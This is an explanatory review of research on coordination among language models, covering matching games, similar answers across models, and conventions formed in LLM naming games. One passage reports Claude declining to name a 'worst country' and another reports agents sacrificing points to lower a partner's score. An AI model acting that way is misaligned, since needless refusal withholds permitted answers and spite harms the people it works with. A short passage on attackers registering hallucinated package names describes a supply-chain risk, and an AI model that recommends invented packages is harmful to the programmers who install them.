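The middle rows show ranges because the results depended on which side the model or program played. GPT-oss was a better partner for these people than another person was, but a simple program was better still. This makes it hard to attribute the result to the model's insight into its partner. A player who readily gives up discs will have fewer disputes with someone who wants them, even without predicting what that person will do.

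Using a larger model mainly improved the human partner's score. With the plain prompt, the human partner averaged 18.8 points with GPT-oss-20B and 32.0 with the larger GPT-oss-120B, while the models' own scores were almost identical, at about 28.5. More reasoning again brought no consistent improvement, with the human partner averaging 24.9, 26.8 and 24.6 points as the reasoning setting rose from low to high.

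In a third test, Aharon and colleagues asked models to predict where 65 missing hikers had been found. A prompt about landmarks and routes helped only when the hiker had been found near a landmark or route. In the cases that GPT-5.5 classified this way, the prompt reduced the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres.

### Five developers' models on 75 prompts

Two flood agents may well come from different developers, and they won't have a list of five tags to choose from. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal test published online, comes closer to that situation. It gave 75 short prompts, such as "An island", to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was told it would earn a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer, up to four points per prompt.

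All five models answered 7 when the prompt asked for a number between 1 and 10, and all five answered "pond" to "A minor lake". Four gave "Springfield" as a minor American town, and four gave the linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an unusual phrase. But these were among the best results. GPT-5 had the highest average, at only 1.84 matches per prompt, and Gemini had the lowest, at 1.64. Overall, two models from different developers gave the same answer 43% of the time.

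Some of the misses are easy to understand. Grok answered "Grok" to "An AI model", a choice that a different model would be unlikely to make. It answered "llama" to "An animal" when the other models said dog or cat. Claude didn't name a worst country in the world, perhaps out of politeness, while the other four models named North Korea.

Grok's answer to "A random looking string" was the 36-character identifier printed as the example in the internet standard for such identifiers. It may be the most famous identifier of its kind, which makes it a less hopeless choice than it looks. But to match it, the other models first had to think of giving that kind of identifier.

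Other misses may have come from the wording. In reply to "A rich man", one model wrote "and a poor man" and another wrote "If I were a Rich Man", as though the task were to complete a phrase. A reader suggested that the models had misunderstood the task and that an example would help. The test's author replied that the models' written reasoning showed they understood the task but resorted to odd answers when no answer was obvious.

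The 43% figure comes from a single answer per model to each prompt, and the author admits he chose the prompts without much care. The experiment had no human participants, so we can't say whether people would do better or worse. The models are also more than a year old.

### Newer models paired with their own copies

Later experiments mostly pair a model with itself, which should be easier. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in one-round games. They told each model only that the other player was the same model. They also rotated the option labels from trial to trial and reversed the rotation before scoring, so a model that always took the first item would not appear to be coordinating.

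The score is −1 for the worst possible joint result, 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 for the best joint result. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that rewarded matching, and two much smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, came close to the leading models in those games. Model size did not predict success. Across the two-player games as a whole, performance changed little as the number of options rose from two to ten.

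This seems far better than the results on the Nottingham questions, but the games offered a different kind of clue. Sinishaw and colleagues showed the models a table of payoffs and mostly avoided ties, so a model could often succeed by finding the largest payoff, which isn't possible with the Leeds tags. Coordination was also much harder in games between two teams, where both teams earned more if their members split among the options in similar proportions. Eight of the 11 models in this test scored below 0 with only two options. Gemma 4 E4B, one of the two best, fell from 0.13 with two options to −0.12 with three.

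*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tested models on a more practical task. Simulated robots on a grid each had to reach a different goal. They exchanged preferences once, and when two or more preferred the same goal, each robot's copy of the model separately named which robot should get it. Every copy had the distances and was told that the others were copies of the same model.

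Across 8,511 conflicts, five of the seven models agreed on the first attempt more than 90% of the time, with Gemma 4 12B reaching 99.0%. The other two, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, agreed 70.7% and 60.6% of the time. Most conflicts involved two robots, which would agree 50% of the time if each tossed a coin.

The poor results are striking because the researchers had turned off random sampling. The copies in a conflict received identical text, except for the part identifying the robot each one controlled. That small difference was enough for Llama 3.1 8B to give conflicting answers in almost four out of ten cases. A firm that gives its flood agent its own name and role changes the text more than this.

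A rule such as "the robot with the lowest number gets the goal" would have produced perfect agreement without a model, but it ignores the distances. The robots finished sooner on average when the models decided. With Qwen2.5-VL, for example, the average fell from 18.13 steps to 15.37. Here too the models had a reason to prefer one match to another, so their success depended partly on working out which robot was better placed.

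Hayler and colleagues included one game that is closer to a pure test of salience. Two players choose a row and a column from an 11-by-11 table, and the rewards form a pattern along the diagonal. One corner of the table is an obvious place to meet, but so is the middle of the diagonal. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.78 out of a maximum of 1 with a copy of itself, and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 0.62. The researchers' general advice on coordination raised these scores to 0.84 and 0.97.

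When the models instead wrote programs to play the game, programs by different developers' models scored an average of 0.93 when paired. The same advice lowered this to 0.73, which is understandable because the advice warns against arbitrary conventions, and players of this game can succeed only by settling on one.

### Reasoning about a partner or shared habit

A reader of the 75-prompt test objected that the models were "echoing common patterns" rather than thinking about each other. The test's author replied with an extract from Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude described the task as a coordination game and looked for the "schelling point answer" that other models would converge on, although the instructions had never used that term.

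The extract shows that Claude understood the task, but not that this understanding changed its answer. A model may think about its partner at length and still give the answer it would have given anyway. All five models chose 7, which in Mehta and colleagues' experiment was the favourite number of people who were just picking, but not of those trying to match. The models may have been following the same habit, though 7 may also be a better choice for matching when the range stops at 10. The author agreed that it would be useful to give the models the same prompts without mentioning matching.

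Aharon and colleagues made that comparison for their questions by including a pick prompt, which didn't ask for a match with a partner. Asking people to coordinate instead of just pick raised their index by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. The corresponding increases were 0.22 and 0.29 for Llama, and 0.15 in both cases for Qwen. The instruction to match a partner therefore had some effect on the models on average, but they reached most of their agreement without it.

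One step of reasoning about the partner should have produced much higher scores. Suppose that a model simply picking one of five options chooses its favourite 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Two runs match with probability 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40, for an index of 2.0, about what Llama and Qwen scored. If the model could identify its favourite and predict that its partner would share it, it would always choose that option when coordinating, and two copies would score 5. The highest average with the plain prompt was 2.50. Pooling different versions explains some of the shortfall, since Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 may have different favourites. But the small gains suggest that the models weren't reliably taking this step.

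The cultural hint worked just as well when models had no partner, so it is weak evidence that they can adjust to one, even though it told them who the partner was. On the question about times of the week, the index with the hint was 4.67 for picking and 4.74 for coordinating. Qwen's Amsterdam average was higher for picking (2.98) than for coordinating (2.80). The hint seems to have produced agreement by changing which option stood out to the model.

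Hayler and colleagues found a clear case of shared habit in a small card game. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can reveal which by playing A or C. Models from different developers separately wrote programs to play the game. In one version, either code works equally well, but nearly all the programs chose the alphabetical one, A for 1 and C for 2, and they averaged 9.53 points out of 10 when paired. In another version, only the reverse code could earn the full 10 points every time. Some programs used it and others kept to alphabetical order. The average for pairs from different developers fell to 6.48, below the 8 points both players could have guaranteed by choosing a safe move.

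But habit can't explain everything. In their Cat and Dog game, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each wrote about what the other player would expect, and reached opposite conclusions. Gemini noted that neither meaning of the light was inherently better, then decided that turning it on should mean the first animal, the cat. GPT-5.2 decided that a light is a warning and so must mean the dog. Both reasoned about a partner, but each treated its own association as the natural one. The models that took the first item on Aharon and colleagues' lists made a similar mistake. They thought about the other model but overlooked that its list might be in a different order.

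Written reasoning can also improve a model's play. When the researchers switched it off in two smaller models, OLMo-3-32B-Think and Qwen3-14B, both played Cat and Dog much worse. Among leading models, the effect of more reasoning varied widely. The table shows how often each model, playing Alice, removed the wall, which is the sensible choice for strangers.

| Reasoning setting | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
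|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 0% | 26% | 6% |
| **Medium** | 13% | 46% | 6% |
| **High** | 74% | 49% | 11% |

At the high reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 usually avoided relying on a code that its partner might not share. More reasoning had the opposite effect on the smaller GPT-5 mini, which more often concluded that a shared convention existed. Its average score fell from 3.23 at the low setting to 0.86 at the high setting.

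In a game called Hint-Guess, models came closest to reasoning as people do. One player knows which of their partner's cards is the target and shows a card from their own hand as a hint, and the partner then guesses the target. In some deals the best hint looks nothing like the target, and the guesser has to realise that a partner who meant the other card would have shown a card more like it. Hayler and colleagues paired models from four developers with one another. The models solved these deals about as well as people had in an earlier study, though each pairing played each type of deal only three times.

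This is better evidence of reasoning about a partner than a matching answer to "An island", because choosing the most similar card would give the wrong result. However, the guesser has a hint to interpret, while an agent choosing a tag alone has nothing from its partner to reason about. The evidence so far suggests that models choosing alone agree mainly because they share habits, so whether two models match depends heavily on how similar their habits are.

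## How alike the answers of separately trained models are

If models choosing alone match mainly because they share habits, they should also give similar answers when nobody has asked them to match. Many ordinary requests, such as for a story, a slogan or a random number, have no single right answer. When separately trained models answer one of these alike, they aren't trying to coordinate, so the similarity must come from the request itself or from what they have in common in how developers made them.

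### Similar answers to open-ended requests

The best-known study of this kind is *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They gathered about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and used 100 of them for their main test, in which 25 models each answered every request 50 times.

To compare the answers, the researchers used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If a and b are the lists for two answers, their similarity is

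cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Answers to different requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82 for pairs of models. Some of the highest averages were between models from different developers. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a model from Alibaba and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each request came from about eight models on average.

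### The reanalysis

In their reanalysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) accepted most of these measurements but disputed what they meant. They began with the study's most striking example, a plot in which metaphors about time fell into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". The plot reduced the long list of numbers representing each answer to two dimensions. When they repeated this with 15 newer models and 12 topics, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation.

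They then had a language model identify what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 new answers and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In 2,150 answers that the original researchers had shared, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The answers had one dominant image and many rare ones, rather than two main images.

This correction makes the example stronger for coordination. Two answers drawn at random from the shared set would both mention a river about 81% of the time, whereas answers split evenly between two images would match only half the time. But time was a favourable topic, because by the main measures a single model's answers varied less on it than on any of the other 11 topics, which included love, travel and the internet.

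The river is also an old human metaphor, so people might agree on it as often as models do. Neither study could test this, because neither has a usable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Their other main objection is to the baseline. Two metaphors about time will look more alike than a metaphor and a chemistry answer, even if they express different ideas, because both are short, figurative sentences about time. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers to the same request that did express different ideas. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with settings meant to make the answers more varied. Some of the likeness between models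 therefore remains under the stricter comparison, but much less than the original baseline implied.

Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers by rewording the request, although Jiang and colleagues had suggested that developers would need to change how they train models. When models were told to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would produce, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers became hard to classify. Even so, if a firm tells its agent to sound original, the agent may avoid the answer that other agents are likely to give, which is a problem when they need to match.

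### Why similar meaning is not enough

#LeedsFlood and #LeedsFloods mean the same thing, so an embedding model would probably give them a similarity close to 1. But a convention about tags, file names or commands works only if everyone produces the same string of characters, and a measure of meaning can be very high when no two strings match.

Jiang and colleagues found some exact matches. Two Alibaba models, qwen-max and qwen-plus, wrote an identical nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o matched only in part of their answers, both using the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe phone cases. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often answers match. Studies of short answers give better evidence because researchers can count identical ones.

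### Favourite numbers

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked 18 lines of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, for a random whole number between 1 and some maximum. Ansari computed the probability that each model assigned to every number in the range instead of collecting samples. Prompting the tuned models in two formats produced 33 usable tests for each range.

On short ranges, the models mostly favored the same number. Between 1 and 5, 3 was the most probable answer in 30 of the 33 tests. Between 1 and 10, 7 was the most probable in 28 of them. People also favor 7, but less strongly. In four older studies that Ansari cites, 1,770 people were asked for a number between 0 and 9, and 28% chose 7.

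Models agree much less on longer ranges. When the range went above 10, no number was the favourite in more than 42% of the tests. Between 1 and 100, the most common favourite was 42, but 73 was the favourite in six tests, 47 in two and 37 in one. 73, 47 and 37 were the popular choices in an earlier study, *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025). *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model chose 42 in 78% of its attempts, while models from five other families favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

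A psychological explanation of the human preference for 7 suggests why the length of the range matters. People asked for a digit may look for one that seems spontaneous, so they rule out the ends of the range, the even numbers, the multiples of three and perhaps 5 as the midpoint, which leaves only 7. Tuned models similarly almost never choose the ends of a range and mostly avoid multiples of 10. Between 1 and 100, though, these rules still leave dozens of numbers, so models can favor the same kinds of random-looking numbers and still choose different ones.

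### Names and passwords

Making up a tag for a new event is more like naming a fictional character than picking a number between 1 and 10, because the writer has to invent it rather than choose from a short list. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by asking models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story. A lighthouse appeared in 51% of them, a character called Elias in 26.5%, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. The name Elias appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of recent English novels.

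This is a lot of repetition for fiction, but it would make a poor convention. Two stories drawn at random from the 20,000 would both contain a lighthouse about 26% of the time and an Elias 7% of the time.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) used the same formula as the coordination index to measure how often characters' first names matched in stories from 20 models in four languages. On average, two characters from the same model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time. The most common names differed by model and by language, so characters from two different models would usually match less often.

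Models seem to settle on a new favourite when the old one is banned. Banning the popular names mostly led them to repeat other names, and when researchers told the model that favoured 42 not to pick it, it chose 37 in 52% of its attempts.

Passwords show even more clearly that a model's answers match each other more often than they match another model's. *Vibe Password Generation*, by the security company Irregular, lists the passwords that three models gave when each was asked for one in 50 separate conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same 16-character password 18 times. Counting its other repeats, two of its passwords picked at random would match about 13% of the time, while a good random generator would essentially never repeat one. The passwords from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also followed obvious patterns, and nearly all of GPT-5.2's began with "v". But no password appears on more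 than one model's list.

### Invented software packages

Programmers install code from public registries by typing a package's name. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. These mistakes are evidence about the tendencies models share, because when two models produce the same made-up name, neither is reproducing the name of a real package.

They are also a security problem, since an attacker can register an invented name and wait for people to install it. The programmer Willison describes in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* how Bar Lanyado noticed models repeatedly recommending "huggingface-cli", a package that did not exist. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months.

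Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming requests to five models from four developers. Together, the models invented 2,282 different names. All five invented 104 of them, or just under 5%. For each pair of models, Churilov divided the number of names both invented by the number at least one invented, and this ratio averaged 0.22.

Of the 104 shared names, 54 differ from a real package's name by a single character, so the models may have made the same mistake with the same package's name. Others probably come from a naming pattern that the models extended too far. Churilov also suggests that tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, which models from several developers then learn.

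The overlap compares lists built up over thousands of requests, so it can include names that two models both invented but never gave in answer to the same question. In an earlier experiment on 16 models, which Churilov's study replicates, 81% of the invented names each came from only one model. Individual models were much more consistent with themselves. When the researchers repeated 500 requests ten times each, all of which had originally produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back every time, although 39% never did.

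*WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that newer models tended to invent one-off names rather than the same one, which points more towards separate mistakes. It tested them only on requests that had previously led to insecure code, so its sample was narrower than Churilov's. Both findings could be true if many models share a few invented names but not the rest.

### Which kinds of shared origin matter

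Models that share more of their training might be expected to match more often, but only the top of the resulting ranking has strong support. The ranking starts with models that have identical weights, followed by models in the same family, models from the same developer, models tuned on common data, and finally models that share only the public text nearly every developer uses.

Ansari's results are the best test of how alike the answers are when models have identical weights. The same models, with the same prompts and settings, ran on two computers that stored numbers in different formats. The most probable answer was the same on both computers in 96.2% of 3,715 comparisons. At low temperature, most of the exceptions occurred when two answers were almost equally probable and a rounding difference changed which one ranked first. When the models always gave their most probable answer, the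 two computers still disagreed in eight of 125 cases.

Changing the prompt reduces agreement between answers more than changing the computer does. One of Ansari's two prompt formats started the model's reply with "Answer:", while the other had the model write the whole reply. Switching formats changed the favourite number between 1 and 30 from 15 to 12 for Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model. The table applies the match-probability formula to this case and to pairs of models with very strong favourites. All models used the "Answer:" format unless the table says otherwise.

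| Models compared | What they share | Favourite numbers | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B and a copy | Weights and prompt | 17 and 17 | Over 99% |
| Qwen3-1.7B and a copy without "Answer:" | Weights | 15 and 12 | At most 20% |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | Developer and family | 17 and 17 | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B | Developer and family | 17 and 15 | Under 3% |
| Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 1B | Developer and family | 17 and 15 | Under 1% |
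| Gemma 3 4B (Google) and Qwen3-4B (Alibaba) | Neither | 17 and 17 | 98% |

These pairs are extreme, but the wider pattern doesn't support the ranking either. Among the 15 tuned models that Ansari compared with their untuned versions, 5 of the 32 pairs from the same developer shared a favourite number between 1 and 30, compared with 22 of the 73 pairs from different developers. There are too few models to show that a common developer makes a match less likely, but there is no sign that it makes one more likely.

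In Churilov's study, the package names invented by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an overlap of only 0.18, one of the lowest of any pair. The highest, 0.34, was between DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Models from the same family coordinated better in Aharon and colleagues' matching games, but those games offered a short list of options, which may let models that are only roughly similar choose the same one.

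Tuning may explain why a model's family is an unreliable guide to its answers. Before tuning, many of Ansari's models spread their answers fairly evenly. Tuning concentrated the choices in all 15 cases, but only three models kept their original favourite. Gemma 3 4B went from choosing 17 slightly less often than chance to choosing it almost every time. Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17 before tuning and almost never chose it afterwards. Two models that begin with the same weights could therefore end up favouring different answers if their developers tune them differently.

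Shared tuning data might instead give models from different developers the same habits. Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of the lighthouse stories in OLMo 3's training data, which the Allen Institute has made public. Eleven words typical of these stories, including "Elias" and "lighthouse", were rare in the web text from the first stage of training. Even among the 78,958 stories in the tuning data, only 3,053 contained any of them. The share of stories containing any of these words was 3% in the examples that the model learned to imitate, 8% in the data that taught it which answers people or graders preferred, and 11% in the data for the last stage, when it produced answers and received rewards for them.

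So a small amount of tuning data may have had a large effect on what the model writes. Hamilton and Mimno think other developers probably used the same preference data, which would explain why their models also write about Elias. That is plausible, but those developers haven't published their data, and Hamilton and Mimno didn't retrain OLMo 3 without the lighthouse stories to see whether it would still write about Elias.

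Developers may also train their models on text written by other companies' models. Jiang and colleagues mention this and shared data sources as possible reasons why DeepSeek's and OpenAI's answers are similar. Churilov likewise can't tell whether models invent some of the same package names because they share training data or because they arrive at similar naming patterns separately.

The effect of overlapping public text is the hardest to measure, because nearly all large models learn from similar collections of web pages and researchers have no comparable group of models without this overlap. It could explain why so many models answer 7 or compare time to a river, since people have written both many times. For the flood in Leeds, public text could teach two models to join a place name to the word "flood", but it could teach them whether to add an "s" only if people had already settled on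 one form for earlier floods.

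## Conventions that form when language models interact repeatedly

Agents that interact more than once can learn from each other's choices, whereas agents that choose in isolation can rely only on the habits they already have. Repeated interaction can therefore lead agents to make the same choice even if they started with different habits. Researchers have studied this mostly with the naming game, in which members of a group meet in pairs and try to use the same name for something.

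### The naming game

In the standard version, simple programs follow fixed rules. Every agent keeps a list of names, which is empty at the start, and each meeting has four steps:

1. Two agents meet at random, one as the speaker and the other as the listener.
2. The speaker picks a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the listener's list contains that name, both agents delete every other name they have.
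4. If it doesn't, the listener adds the name to its list.

Suppose the speaker has stored both #LeedsFlood and #LeedsFloods, while the listener has stored only #LeedsFloods. If the speaker uses #LeedsFloods, both agents keep that tag and delete the rest. If it uses #LeedsFlood, the listener stores that tag too, and the two agents may or may not match next time.

Every success removes competing names from circulation, and a name that more agents know is more likely to succeed. One name therefore eventually takes over, even though no agent sees the whole group or tries to make it agree. According to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), the number of meetings this takes grows in proportion to N^(3/2), where N is the size of the group. A group four times as large needs eight times as many meetings, or twice as many per agent.

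People can also reach a shared name this way, but whether they do depends on who meets whom. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2015 experiment in which one name took over when anyone could meet anyone else, but none did when each person had only a few fixed neighbours.

### Groups of 24 language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, replaced the fixed rules with language models. In each round, two agents from a group of 24 simultaneously chose one of ten letters, which each agent saw in a different random order. Each gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained an instruction to maximise its own points and a record of its last five rounds, including its partners' choices. The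 prompt described a game with one other player and never mentioned a group, although the partner usually changed from round to round.

An agent therefore had precedent to draw on for every choice after its first. At first several letters were about equally popular. Then one spread quickly until every agent used it. The researchers ran groups of Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one model per group. All but the Llama 2 groups had a shared letter by population round 15. If a population round means one meeting per member of the group, as it does in the team's later work, 15 rounds come to 360 meetings, or about 30 per agent.

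Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet. The latter settled on A, which agents with no memory already overwhelmingly preferred. Interaction added little in that case, because isolated agents would usually have matched anyway.

Llama 3 groups still agreed when Ashery and colleagues rewrote the instructions as a narrative or a bulleted list. But the researchers also report that agents often treated the other player as an opponent, and sometimes accepted a loss to reduce the other player's score. A flood agent instructed to outperform other services might do the same, even though both services would gain from sharing a tag.

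### How an unbiased agent can belong to a biased group

Over many runs, some letters became the convention far more often than others, which would not be expected if all ten were equally good. The favourites differed between models. Ashery and colleagues call this unevenness collective bias. It appeared even in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, which had shown no significant preference among the ten letters when their memories were empty.

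To find the cause, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on its first move, statistically no different from a coin toss. After one success it repeated the successful letter 99.4% of the time, and after one failure it switched 97.3% of the time. But once it had a longer history, it did not treat the letters equally. The table shows how often it chose its last partner's letter after a failed match.

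| What the agent remembers | Last partner used M | Last partner used Q |
|---|---|---|
| **One failure** | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| **Two failures, having switched in between** | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| **A success, then a failure** | 93.6% | 84.1% |

An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same figure in both columns. After one failure, the difference slightly favours Q. After two, it strongly favours M, because an agent whose last partner used M usually chooses M next, while an agent whose last partner used Q chooses Q less than half the time. Averaged over the likely histories, 56% of third choices were M. Agents then met M more often, succeeded with it more often and repeated it, and all 40 runs ended with everyone using M.

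This unequal treatment can also help agents agree. Suppose two copies of Llama 3.1 meet only each other, as two flood services might, and one has just used Q and the other M. Both will probably switch, so they have only about a 5% chance of matching in the next round. If they miss again, they have a 53% chance of matching in the round after that (second row of the table), nearly always on M. If each always copied its partner's last choice, they would swap letters forever.

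Tuning may not be the source of the bias. Ashery and colleagues repeated the test on a version of Llama 3.1 from before it was tuned to follow instructions, replacing the letters with two meaningless strings, XtmT2C and hsa1P6. The model again split almost evenly between the two on its first choice, but it chose one of them 63% of the time on its second. This means developers can't find out which convention a group will adopt by asking a single agent what it prefers, or even by watching its second move.

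### How a few stubborn agents overturn a convention

Once a group had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other one. Researchers call such agents a committed minority, and the smallest share that can convert everyone else is the critical mass. The table shows how many committed agents were needed to overturn each letter and how often M had won in ordinary runs.

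| Model | Runs won by M | Group size in this test | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3** | 40 of 40 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| **Llama 3.1** | 40 of 40 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 26 of 40 | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| **Llama 2** | 36 of 40 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The critical mass of zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q on their own, even when every agent remembered only successful rounds with Q. At the other extreme, Llama 2 groups gave up M only when two thirds of the agents were committed to Q. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers ran each test only ten times, or three times for Llama 3. In a comparable experiment with people, the critical mass was about 25%.

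Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, repeated the test with ten names and smaller, freely downloadable models. He tried to overturn the conventions of nine models. A minority of 20% was enough for two of them, 30% for another two, and 40% for three. No minority he tried, up to 40%, overturned the conventions of the last two, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Conventions among language models can thus be much easier or much harder to overturn than human ones, depending on the model and the name.

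### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, disputed that Ashery and colleagues had found spontaneous conventions. They found a rule in the experiment's code that made agents forget all other names after a match. One of their objections was that this rule made later matches on the same name more likely by construction, so agreement was trivial.

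Barrie and Törnberg also argued that the models might recognise the experiment. The models have probably learned from some of the many published papers about coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what theory the setup resembled, what a player should do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. Fewer, but still many, predicted that the players would settle on one choice. The groups might therefore have been reproducing a result from their training data.

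In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues defended the forgetting rule as a standard part of the naming game. They added that it works only within a pair, so it can't explain why different pairs end up with the same name. If every pair kept the first name that worked, the group would not settle on one name.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), the team's next paper, better answers the first objection. Each agent remembers its last five rounds, successful or not, and nearly all the groups still agreed. The forgetting rule may have helped in the first study, but conventions form without it. However, two of Bin Tareaf's 12 models, Qwen1.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, never formed a convention in his standard setup.

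On the second objection, Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. The advice to repeat a successful choice makes sense with a single partner, but agents that followed it rigidly in a group would block agreement. The agents in the experiment were more flexible. As the earlier table shows, a Llama 3.1 agent that succeeded and then failed usually switched to its latest partner's letter.

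In their reply, Ashery and colleagues also point to the committed minorities, arguing that a model reciting a known ending would keep to the established name. This rules out only a crude kind of recitation. A model could also have learned from its training text to copy recent partners in such a game, which would lead it to adopt a persistent minority's name too.

Barrie and Törnberg are therefore probably right that models bring relevant knowledge to the game, and nobody has shown that models would play as well without it. But the theory of coordination games gives a model no reason to choose Q over M. Knowing the theory also can't explain why Llama 3.1 responds differently to mirror-image histories, or why it abandons a working convention. The origin of the skill also matters less for predicting what deployed agents will do than for a theory of how conventions first arise, because deployed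 agents have learned from the same kinds of text and would bring the same knowledge.

Bin Tareaf's study suggests that shared habits still help models agree. His models agreed quickly when they all saw the ten names in the same order. When he gave each agent its own random order, seven of the eight models still agreed every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth, Qwen2.5 7B, agreed in only two of three runs. He concludes that agents mostly rely on a shared preference among the names and negotiate when something disrupts it. Irrelevant details could also determine whether a convention formed. Phi-3 formed one in 90% of runs when a sentence described the agent's character, and in none when a table gave the same description.

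### Who supplies the reason to match

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, raise a different concern about these experiments. The researchers told every agent that it would gain points by matching, and theorists already knew that such rewards produce conventions. The results show that language models can sustain a convention when someone gives them a reason to, but not which conventions they would form for reasons of their own. A firm might tell its purchasing agent to get a good deal, for example, but nobody scores that agent on using the same terms as the seller's agent.

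*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) describes a naming game with no rewards and no correct answer. A group of 24 GPT-4o agents choosing among three names still moved away from an even split. Models may continue whatever pattern they see in their recent history, whether or not matching benefits them. That would make it easier for flood agents to agree on a tag even if their developers never mentioned tags, but it would also help a useless or harmful convention spread.

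Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, examined the pattern of choices more closely. They compared the choices of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents with two simple rules. Under the first, an agent predicts what its partner will do from what recent partners have done, and chooses the best response. Under the second, it repeats whatever has earned it the most points. With the payoffs of the naming game, the first rule gives letter i the value

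U(i) = 100b(i) − 50(1 − b(i)),

where b(i) is the share of remembered rounds in which a partner chose that letter. The value rises with b(i), so the rule amounts to choosing the letter that recent partners have used most. This rule described the agents' choices well. They were behaving as if they expected new partners to resemble old ones, which is close to what the definition of a convention requires. But a model that merely copied the commonest letter in its prompt would make the same choices without having any expectation about its partner.

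### Larger groups

Running thousands of language models for thousands of rounds takes a lot of computation. Flint and colleagues reduced this for games with two words. An agent that remembers up to five rounds can have only 1,365 different memories, so the researchers recorded the probability that the model would choose each word for every possible memory. They then simulated large groups by looking up those probabilities. The results closely matched those from groups that used the actual models.

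The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B on 11 pairs of words, mostly from a collection of social stereotypes. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. For instance, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

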